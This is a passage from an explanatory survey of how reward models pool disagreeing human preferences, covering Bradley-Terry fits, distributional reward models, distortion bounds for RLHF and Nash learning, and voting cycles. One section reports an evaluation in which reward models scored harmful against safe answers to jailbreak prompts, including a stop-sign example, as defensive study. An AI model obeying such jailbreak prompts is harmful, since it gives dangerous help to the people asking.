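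The earlier result that unlimited comparisons can determine a person's utilities doesn't apply to pooled data. It requires each person's choice rate, and pooled data contain only the average.

### A small gain for many and a large loss for a few

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how far apart average utility and the learned reward can be. In their model, people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose that 70% of people gain 1 from option A over the alternative, and 30% lose 10. The average utility of A is

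$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 10=-2.3.$$

Those who gain 1 choose A 73.1% of the time, and those who lose 10 almost never do. Overall, people choose A 51.2% of the time (0.7 × 73.1%). The reward model therefore scores A slightly above the alternative, by $\log(0.512/0.488)\approx 0.047$.

Changing the size of the minority's loss shows where the information goes:

| Loss to each person in the 30% | Average utility of A | How often people choose A | Learned reward of A |
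|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.047 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.047 |

Once the 30% reject A every time, a larger loss can't make them reject it more often, so it doesn't change the comparisons. The data would look the same if every person gained 0.047 from A.

Even a reward this small matters when the KL penalty is weak. With τ = 0.05, training raises the share of A from 50% to 72%. If the reward were the true average of −2.3, the policy would almost never write A. Distortion measures how bad such losses are in the worst case.

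### Who counts for less

Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for how much each person counts. It applies when utilities are linear, meaning that each response has numerical features, such as warmth and accuracy, and person $i$ values them with a list of weights $w_i$. It also assumes that the differences in features between compared responses follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The fitted reward then values the features in proportion to

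$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[v_i\,w_i\big],\qquad v_i=\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ chooses the first response in a pair. Average utility would use $\mathbb{E}_i[w_i]$, which gives everyone the same weight.

The factor $v_i$ is the average variance of person $i$'s choices. It is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and close to 0 for someone who nearly always has a clear favourite. People who care most make the most predictable choices, so their utilities get the smallest weight.

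Suppose that half of all people care only about warmth and the other half only about accuracy, ten times as strongly. If utility gaps in the warmth group have a standard deviation of 1, that group gets a weight of about 0.207 and the accuracy group gets about 0.039. Accuracy counts ten times as much as warmth in average utility, but only about 1.9 times as much in the learned reward.

In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, because their weight shrinks towards zero while their utilities grow just as fast. The paper overstates this when it says that, in the limit, the fit ignores people with the strongest preferences. If the second group cared a million times as strongly, the learned reward would still value accuracy about 1.9 times as much as warmth. The same happened with the 30% who opposed option A. They brought its choice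 rate down from 73% to 51%, but couldn't bring it any lower.

The fit can be biased even when disagreement balances exactly. In another example from the paper, half the people value two features at 2 and −1, and the other half value them at 0 and 1. The second feature's average value is 0, but the first group has stronger preferences overall and so gets less weight. The fit therefore gives the second feature a positive value, about 0.23 times the first feature's.

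To estimate the effect more realistically, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 200 people from summaries of their responses to a survey of about 500 questions. For each of 43,834 pairs of answers, the model estimated how likely each person was to prefer one answer to the other. The standard fit ranked about 12% of the pairs in the opposite order to the simulated people's average utility. This rose to 18% when the researchers multiplied the variance between people's utilities by 12. The sign estimator, the paper's proposed alternative to the standard fit, reduced the original 12% to 8%. Simulated people may disagree less or differently than real ones, and some of the 12% may come from limited data instead of disagreement.

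### Whether stronger preferences should count for more

These results count as failures only if average utility is the right target. Aouad and colleagues defend that target with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Roughly, if individuals and society both make rational choices under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a sum of individual utilities. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns gambles and their utilities concern definite outcomes.

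Siththaranjan and colleagues are less sure that strong preferences should get their full weight. They think full weight would have helped in the Pell Grant case, but warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. If 999 people each gain 1 from a response and one fanatic loses 1,000, removing the response raises average utility, whereas Borda count would give the fanatic no more weight than anyone else.

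It is also hard to know how strongly people feel. Because choice sharpness multiplies the utility gap, a careful rater with mild preferences can make exactly the same choices as a careless rater with strong ones. A method that gave more weight to consistent choosers would favour both passionate and careful people, and we can't tell them apart from comparisons alone. Limiting everyone's influence avoids this problem, but it also limits the influence of the students who need the grant.

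### Predicting a spread of scores

Developers can at least try to find out where a single score hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for this purpose. Their reward model predicts a spread of utilities for each response, and the spread represents how much the response's value varies with the hidden context.

One version, the mean-and-variance model, predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $s(a)$. When a person chooses $a$ over $b$, the loss is

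$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $a$ has a mean 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that people choose $a$ 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, the figure falls to 64%. The second version, the categorical model, assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores (ten in the experiments), so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

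Comparing a response with many others can show how much its value varies between people. A middling response that everyone values similarly should beat nearly all worse responses and lose to nearly all better ones. If a middling response instead wins about half the time against both, different people probably value it very differently.

The paper measures hidden context across a whole dataset with a version of the statistic $r^2$:

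$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}.$$

This is the share of variation in utility that the responses explain. Hidden context accounts for the rest, so a value of 1 would mean that hidden context has no effect.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial data. Each response was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was $a$ for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was $2a$ for half the people and 0 for the other half, so the average utility was still $a$ and was highest at $a = 1$. But the Borda count rises to about 0.9 as $a$ approaches 0.8, drops to 0.45 at $a = 0.8$, and recovers only to 0.55 at $a = 1$, the same as at $a = 0.45$. The scores from standard preference learning closely followed the Borda count, as the theorem predicts. The distributional models correctly predicted a wide spread of utilities above 0.8.

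### A test with conflicting instructions

A harder test used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. These goals conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. If the reward model isn't given the rater's goal, that goal is hidden context.

In the original data, a model could infer the rater's goal from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite goal. When GPT-3.5 and the human raters had the same goal, they agreed 63% of the time, about as often as raters and researchers agreed in the original project.

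The mean-and-variance model had an $r^2$ of 0.53 on the mixed data, compared with 0.89 on helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on harmlessness data alone. The categorical model's $r^2$ was also lowest on the mixed data, at 0.41, compared with 0.63 and 0.53. The conflict was therefore detectable from $r^2$, but values are comparable only within one type of model, since the first model scored 0.53 on the mixed data and the second scored the same on harmlessness data alone.

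The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an AI model into giving harmful answers. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how often it agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. For the distributional models, they tried scoring each response by the low end of its spread (the 1st percentile) instead of by its mean:

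| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mixed, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, mixed, scored by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mixed, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
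| Categorical, mixed, scored by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Scoring responses by the low end of the categorical model's spread reduced this to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came entirely from the change in scoring, since both distributional models, when scored by their means, preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful response had a higher mean than the refusal but also a wider spread, so its low end was lower.

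The researchers tested only how the reward models scored existing responses and didn't use the models to train a policy. The relabelling also made the conflict harder to infer than in the original dataset, so the results don't show how much hidden context ordinary preference data contain.

Scoring a response by the low end of its range works here because the worst case is a harmful answer, but it would probably make the Pell Grant problem worse. Scores for grant information vary widely because some students value it enormously, and penalizing that spread would lower its score further. The method avoids responses that people disagree about, including those that a minority badly needs.

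### What the spread can't tell

A wide spread alone isn't enough to tell what caused it. The people who rated the warm reply may have been careless, they may have wanted different things, or half may have been told to judge tone and the other half usefulness. Careless raters may need more time, and mixed instructions call for separate reward models. If the raters really disagree, developers have to decide whose preference to follow.

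In theory, the spread excludes the reward model's uncertainty from limited data and should remain even with unlimited comparisons. Later work has not always distinguished this uncertainty from disagreement among raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the spread of its predicted scores as both a measure of the model's confidence and a way to capture that disagreement.

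The mean-and-variance loss also treats the utilities of two responses as independent, although the same person judges both. Suppose half of people value two responses at 10 and 9, and the other half value them at 1 and 0. Opinions of each response vary widely, but everyone prefers the first, so comparisons between the two would suggest little or no spread.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, identify another ambiguity. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the size of either. This doesn't affect $r^2$, because the doubling cancels out. The researchers also found that models trained only on comparisons produced strongly correlated means and standard deviations, which suggests the models hadn't properly separated how good a response was from how much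 people disagreed about it.

Their solution adds two coarse labels to each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the high threshold 50% of the time. Its mean quality must then be 1. The standard deviation is 2 if the response passes the low threshold 84% of the time, and about 1 if it passes 98% of the time.

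On MultiPref, a dataset with several raters per comparison, adding labels from a DeepSeek model raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark to 80.4%, from 71.7% for a standard model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy was 58.2%, slightly below the standard model's 59.3%. The comparison models didn't have the extra labels, so some of the improvement may come from the DeepSeek model's judgment rather than from better estimates of the spread. Labels from a language model also can't show how much people disagree.

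Repeated ratings from people provide a more direct check. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rate the same response from 0 to 4. For 43% of responses, the helpfulness ratings were at least 2 points apart, and 24% received both low and high ratings. A bell curve describes such cases badly, because if half the raters give a response 0 and half give it 4, the curve peaks at 2, a rating that nobody gave.

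Their reward model can predict a distribution of any shape. It gradually refines random noise into a score, and repeats this many times to build up the distribution. Its predictions for helpfulness were closer to the human ratings than those of a baseline that assigned every response the same overall distribution, but for correctness the baseline did better on two of the three measures. The model predicted several separate peaks for 63% of responses that had divided the raters, but also, wrongly, for 38% of those on which ratings differed by at most 1 point.

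The training target may also affect how well a model learns the spread of ratings. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports that models trained to predict the whole distribution of ratings also captured how much raters disagreed, while training a model to predict the variance directly could make it fit noise.

Penalising spread has had much smaller benefits outside the jailbreak test. When Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each mean score, their model's accuracy in choosing the best of several responses rose by less than 0.4 percentage points. Using the spread to set aside the 30% most uncertain decisions helped more, raising accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, a benchmark covering helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers could send the uncertain cases to people, who could check whether the raters had made mistakes,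 followed different instructions or simply disagreed.

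## How much average benefit pooling can lose

When a reward model ranks two replies in the wrong order, the harm depends on how much worse the favoured reply is, which can range from slightly worse on average to nearly useless. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case when people disagree.

### Distortion

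Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same β for everyone. In the basic case, each comparison comes from a new, anonymous person. The number of comparisons is unlimited, so none of the loss comes from asking too few people. The distortion of a method is

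$$\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method achieves}}.$$

The numerator is what developers could achieve if they knew everyone's utilities. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, while a distortion of 2 means that in some population it gives people only half the benefit they could have had.

Utilities run from 0 to 1, so β determines how often someone picks a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0. They pick the higher-valued response 73% of the time at β = 1, 99.3% at β = 5 and 99.995% at β = 10.

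### What noisy choices reveal

Voting theorists have studied distortion since 2006, mostly for voters who always pick the option they prefer. In that setting, votes don't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, so distortion can be large. Borda count has infinite distortion, and even the best methods that choose winners partly at random have distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

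Bradley-Terry choices carry more information. Suppose 60 of 100 people value a warm reply 0.02 more than a blunt one, while the other 40 value the blunt reply 1 more. If nobody made mistakes, the warm reply would win 60% of comparisons. With β = 5, the 60 people choose it only about 52% of the time, because they barely care, and the other 40 almost never choose it. The warm reply therefore wins 32% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores the blunt reply higher.

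Pooling choices can lose average utility because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap between responses grows. At β = 5, widening the gap from 0 to 0.2 raises the choice rate by 23 percentage points, while widening it from 0.8 to 1 raises it by about 1 point. If the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with its utility, pooled choices would reveal average utility exactly.

### Deriving the bound

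Gölz and colleagues answer it by trapping the curve between two straight lines. For a utility gap $d$ between 0 and 1, the curve lies below its tangent at zero and above the line that joins its two ends:

$$\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,d\;\le\;\sigma(\beta d)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,d.$$

At β = 5, the two slopes are 0.49 and 1.25. For negative gaps the inequalities reverse. Now take a person who values one response at $u$ and another at $v$. Since utilities are never negative, the two cases combine into a single inequality:

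$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u-\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

The right side is linear, so averaging over people preserves its form. The left side becomes the first response's win rate minus one half, and $u$ and $v$ become average utilities. The same holds for policies that mix several responses.

Suppose that a policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the best policy. The left side is then at least zero, and rearranging gives

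$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best policy}}{\text{average utility of this policy}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}\;=\;\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This factor is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. Unlike the factors in older voting results, it doesn't grow with the number of responses. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this factor by training a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

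The bound improves as people choose less reliably, because when β is close to 0, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range and the factor approaches 1. But developers then need many comparisons to notice a difference between responses. At β = 0.1, a response that everyone values at 1 beats a response that everyone values at 0 only 52.5% of the time.

### Why no method can do better

No method can guarantee a smaller factor when each person gives only one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which the two responses in every comparison are equally likely to be preferred, even though one response is better than the rest.

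In an example with β = 5, about 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. When the special response is compared with another, the small group almost always chooses it, and the large group chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so it wins exactly half the time overall. Yet its average utility is about 0.025, compared with about 0.010 for every other response, a ratio of 2.53.

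A method that receives only coin flips can only guess. With two responses, it would guess right half the time, and the ratio would be about 1.4. With 1,000 responses, it would almost always miss the special one, so the ratio would be close to 2.53. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the limit still holds if the method uses earlier answers to choose the next pair to ask about.

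Linking several answers from the same person could help. Suppose each person compares the special response with three others, choosing independently each time. About 13.7% of people would pick it all three times, compared with 12.5% if everyone were flipping coins. With enough people, we could detect that difference.

Common methods don't use such links. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds with several comparisons per person for any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response head to head. RLHF and Nash learning both have this property without a KL limit. This sensible-sounding property does harm here because a tiny change to the example makes the special response narrowly lose every pairing while remaining the best on average.

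### RLHF without a KL limit

If nothing keeps the policy near the reference policy, RLHF assigns all probability to the response with the highest Borda count. That response does well against the responses developers sampled, but it may lose to the best response. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to apply their inequality twice, so the upper limit for RLHF is the square of the factor.

They also construct cases that set a lower limit. Nearly all the sampled responses in these cases are the same mediocre one, so each response's score depends on how it does against that one. The best response almost exactly ties with it. A worse response beats it very slightly and wins. Evaluating the formulas in the paper gives these limits:

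| β | Lowest possible distortion, attained by Nash learning | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large β, the lower limit on RLHF's distortion approaches β, about twice the best possible distortion. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two methods produce the same policies in this setting. At β = 1, the choice of method hardly matters.

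### An exponential loss near the reference policy

In practice, training also keeps the policy near the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues model this as a fixed limit on KL divergence and compare each method with the best policy within that limit. The guarantee for Nash learning stays the same under this limit and carries over to the more usual KL penalty, but the limit can make RLHF perform extremely badly.

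The example has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. At β = 10, about 1 person in 2,200 values $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. On average, $c$ is worth nearly 1, $a$ about 0.1 and $b$ about 0.0005.

Suppose nearly all the responses developers sample for comparison are $c$. Then $a$ and $b$ almost always appear against $c$, and almost always lose. But $b$ wins about 5 times in 10,000 and $a$ only 3.5, because the few people who want $b$ choose it nearly every time, while hardly anyone chooses $a$ over $c$ except by accident. The fitted reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$. In direct comparisons $a$ would beat $b$ 73% of the time, but those comparisons are too rare to affect the fit.

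This ordering would do no harm if the policy could simply write $c$, which has the highest score. But suppose that the reference policy writes $a$ and $b$ equally often and $c$ hardly ever. The KL limit allows the policy to move all its weight from $a$ to $b$ or the other way round, since either move produces a divergence of only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. But $c$ is so rare at the start that no permitted policy can write it often enough to matter. That leaves $a$ and $b$, which RLHF ranks in the wrong order, so it selects $b$. The best permitted policy nearly always writes $a$, which is about 220 times as good.

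In this construction the ratio is roughly $e^{\beta}/(10\beta)$. That is about 3 at β = 5, 220 at β = 10 and 21,800 at β = 15. Nash learning could lose at most a factor of 5 at β = 10, because it takes into account how $a$ and $b$ do against each other.

The example is extreme. If $a$ and $b$ are sampled equally often at β = 10, $b$ scores higher than $a$ only if $c$ makes up more than 99.9% of the samples. The reference policy must also almost never write $c$. Developers are unlikely to collect data this lopsided on purpose, but milder versions could arise when they reuse comparisons of another model's responses.

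### When pairs are not sampled independently

The results so far assume that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. Without this assumption, some pairings could be much more common than under independent draws, for instance if strong responses were mostly compared with other strong responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

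Gölz and colleagues see the same danger in leaderboards. The comparison website Arena ranks AI models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices, although users bring very different tasks. It also samples adaptively, choosing new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues prove that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one further down, but they leave open whether adaptive sampling actually distorts the rankings.

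### A defence of RLHF

Gölz and colleagues also left open what happens when the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy itself, a natural case because developers often sample from the model they are about to train. This would remove the problem in the three-response example. The reference policy writes mostly $a$ and $b$, so most comparisons between different responses would be between those two. Response $a$ would win 73% of them, and RLHF would move towards $a$.

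In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, which can't go beyond a set range. They find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

The mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy is measured by $B$, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two. In the regime of KL regularisation that the paper calls representative, the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is at most proportional to $\beta$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

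$B$ grows slowly because it is logarithmic. If no response is more than 1,000 times as common in one distribution as in the other, $B$ can be 6.9. For a ratio of a million, it is 13.8, only twice as large. This is why the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* can describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The formula gives only a growth rate with unspecified constants, so putting in β = 5 and $B$ = 6.9 doesn't give a usable estimate of the loss.

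The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, including one so large that the policy almost never produces the response that dominates the comparisons. Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and clip the rewards. Together, the papers show that disagreement between people always carries some risk to average utility, and that on its own it can reduce average utility by a factor proportional to β at worst. Losses far beyond this require both disagreement and comparison data unlike what the reference policy produces.

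The source of the comparisons therefore matters in practice. Developers are close to the favourable case when they ask people to compare fresh samples from their own reference policy. There is a mismatch when they train on a public dataset whose responses came from other models, as NVIDIA did for part of Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can also create a mismatch, because the later samples no longer come from the reference policy.

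### Realistic values of β

All of these limits depend on β. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.60, which gives Nash learning a guarantee of about 2.34, a factor they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. They get this β by assuming, without measuring, that someone picks their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. If this happened 10% of the time, β would be 2.2 and the factor 1.37. At 0.1%, β would be 6.9 and the factor 3.46.

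A wrong guess for β therefore has little effect on the guarantee for Nash learning, but a large effect on the exponential example. Estimating β directly would require the same people to choose repeatedly between responses they value very differently. Anonymous single comparisons aren't enough, because we can't tell whether conflicting choices come from people being inconsistent or from people disagreeing with each other.

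Brodkey and colleagues explicitly assume that all raters share the same β, which is also a strong assumption. Suppose that half of the raters click at random, although they would get a utility of 1 from response $b$ and 0 from $a$. The other half choose with β = 10, and get 0.01 from $a$ and 0 from $b$. Response $a$ wins just over half of the comparisons, but the average utility of $b$ is 100 times as high. Neither RLHF nor Nash learning could detect this, because the random clicks contain no information about how much those raters would benefit from $b$.

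### Why the worst case is not a forecast

A distortion of 2.53 means that somebody can construct a population in which pooling loses 60% of the possible benefit, not that it usually loses that much. In the coin-flip example, nobody in the large group gets more than 0.01 from any response, and the whole loss is about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ratio also depends on where zero is on the scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility in that example would leave the choices unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.53 to 1.03. When even a poor answer is of some use, a ratio measured from zero can make a small difference look large. The ratio is more informative when the worse response is worthless.

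Measurements on ordinary preferences are more useful than constructed examples for predicting typical losses. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against ratings they had held back. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group that fared worst. This loss is much smaller than in the constructed examples, though simulated choices by coffee drinkers are weak evidence about users of an AI assistant.

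A policy with low distortion can also produce a poor result, because distortion compares it only with the best single policy for everyone. Suppose half of all people value only warm replies and half value only blunt ones. Every policy that treats them alike gives an average utility of 0.5, so every such policy has a distortion of 1, the lowest possible value. A policy that could tell the two groups apart would reach an average utility of 1. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for successful alignment, and leave measures of fairness to later work.

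### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

Distortion is defined in terms of average utility, and averaging utilities assumes that a gain of 0.5 for one person is worth as much as a gain of 0.5 for another. The economist Lionel Robbins objected in 1932 that no observation can establish this. Harsanyi's theorem, which Aouad and colleagues appeal to, supports adding up individual utilities, but someone still has to decide how much weight each person's utility gets.

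The model used here compares the strength of different people's preferences by assuming that everyone has the same β. If two people choose between two replies with equal consistency, the model treats them as caring equally about the difference, although one of them may care less but choose more carefully.

The loss in the coin-flip example depends on whether everyone's values are on a common scale. The special response was 2.53 times as good because 2.5% of people valued it at 1. If the benefit to each of them were only 0.4 on a truly common scale, the special response would be worth about 0.010 on average, the same as the others, and choosing at random would lose nothing.

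## Other rules for combining people's preferences

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee of the methods compared so far, but the guarantee applies to average utility and assumes one anonymous comparison per person. Other rules require different data or are designed for a different goal, such as protecting the group that fares worst. The rules can lead to different choices even when there are three possible replies.

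### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose 100 people rank replies A, B and C from best to worst. Of these, 25 rank them A, B, C; 35 rank them B, C, A; 30 rank them C, A, B; and 10 rank them C, B, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

A standard reward model has to rank the replies, and it does so by Borda count. Against the other two replies, A wins 40% of the time on average, B 52.5% and C 57.5%, so C ranks highest. The fitted rewards for C and B differ by only about 0.13. But with τ = 0.05 and a reference policy that writes all three equally often, the trained policy writes C about 94% of the time, although 60% of people prefer B to C.

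Many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the example, each response beats exactly one other, so all three tie.

Dong and colleagues measure how far a cycle is from fitting any set of scores. They convert each win rate into the score gap that would produce it, here 0.20 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 1.10 for C over A. Real score gaps around a loop must add up to zero, but these add up to 1.70. They prove that a reward model's unavoidable loss grows at least with the square of this sum, and extend the argument to DPO. Training the representation together with the reward doesn't guarantee a good balance between telling responses apart and exposing cycles.

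It is less clear how often cycles arise in practice. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu and others (a different team from the survey's) that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. In the simplest random model, though, the number of responses matters much more. If a large crowd ranks three options at random, a majority cycle occurs about 9% of the time, and adding more people barely changes that. Ninety-nine responses can be split into 33 separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one of those groups has a cycle is about 95%.

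Real people don't rank answers at random, and cycles should be rarer when most people agree on what makes an answer good. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm, since a well-trained policy wouldn't produce any of them.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery deals with a cycle by choosing among the replies at random. Define the margin of $a$ over $b$ as the share of people who prefer $a$ minus the share who prefer $b$:

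$$M(a,b)=P(a\succ b)-P(b\succ a).$$

A lottery $p$ is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery $q$ is at least zero:

$$\sum_{a,b}p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b)\ge 0\quad\text{for every } q.$$

In the example, A beats B by 0.10, B beats C by 0.20, and C beats A by 0.50. In a cycle of three, each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 25%, B gets 62.5% and C gets 12.5%. Against someone who always writes A, the lottery loses 0.625 × 0.10 when it draws B and gains 0.125 × 0.50 when it draws C. These cancel, and the same happens against B and C.

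The lottery doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers. C is the first choice of 40 people, more than either of the others, yet it has the smallest probability. And if one reply beats every other, even by 51 to 49, the lottery always chooses it.

Munos and colleagues applied the same idea to whole policies in 2023 and called it Nash learning from human feedback. In place of a reward model, developers fit a model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then train the policy against versions of itself, looking for

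$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the solution is the maximal lottery. In practice each policy also pays a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the game with these penalties has exactly one equilibrium.

Nash learning can still choose badly. In the 70/30 example, where 70% of people gain 1 from option A and 30% lose 10, people choose A 51.2% of the time, so with no penalty the policy always outputs A. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allows the alternative to be up to 5 times as good as A in this example. When utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, β is 10 and the alternative is 4.3 times as good.

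A practical difficulty is that language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose the sample contains three paraphrases of C and one copy each of A and B. Counting ties as half a win, B now wins 55% of its comparisons and C wins 53%, so the Borda winner changes from C to B even though nobody's preferences have changed. If the copies are exact, a maximal lottery divides C's 12.5% probability among them. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can alter the lottery, however small their differences.

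Procaccia and colleagues proposed correcting the standard fit by giving each response less weight when it has many close neighbours. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores if people's preferences vary smoothly across responses. Developers still have to decide how to measure closeness.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the single reward model and change only its loss. Their sign estimator replaces cross-entropy, which depends on how far apart two scores are, with a classification loss that depends only on whether the chosen response has the higher score. Minimising this loss makes the scores agree with as many choices as possible. If each response can have any score and raters compare all pairs equally often, this is Kemeny's rule from voting theory. In the cycle, this rule ranks the replies B, C, A, contradicting only the narrowest of the three majorities.

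The estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if disagreement is symmetric around the average. Let $t$ be the average utility gap between two responses, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far a person's own gap differs from $t$. The share of choices that go to the first response is

$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(t+\varepsilon)\big].$$

This share rises with $t$. If deviations of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ are equally common, then at $t=0$ everyone who leans towards the first response has a counterpart who leans equally far towards the second, so $g(0)=\tfrac12$. The first response therefore wins a majority exactly when it is better on average.

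Two groups of equal size always meet this condition. In the earlier example, half of the people cared about accuracy ten times as strongly as the other half cared about warmth. With enough data, the sign estimator would recover this factor of ten, while the standard fit would give about 1.9.

For general utilities, the paper assumes that people's deviations from the average are symmetric for each response separately, which is not quite enough for its proof. Suppose that three equally large groups deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on one response, and by 0, 1 and −1 on another. Each set of deviations is symmetric, but the differences between them, −1, −1 and 2, are not. If the first response is 0.1 better on average, people still choose it only 49% of the time. For linear utilities, the paper assumes that people's whole lists of weights are symmetric around the average, which is enough.

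Neither form of symmetry holds in the 70/30 example. The average gap is −2.3, so the majority deviates from it by +3.3 and the minority by −7.7. Option A still wins 51.2% of the choices, and the sign estimator picks it.

The paper's simulation didn't impose symmetry on its digital twins, which are simulated people calibrated to real users. The sign estimator still reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the fitted weights and the true average weights from 63° to 41°. So the method can help when its symmetry assumption isn't built in, although 41° is still a large error, given that 90° means no relation.

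With linear utilities, the estimator's error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ for $n$ comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. According to the paper, the best earlier methods that allowed equally general disagreement between people had errors that shrank as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 15 features, those methods would need about 33,000 times as much data to halve the error.

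The sign estimator recovers the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between them. Developers therefore have to set the scale of the reward some other way before they can choose a sensible KL penalty.

### Axioms for linear reward models

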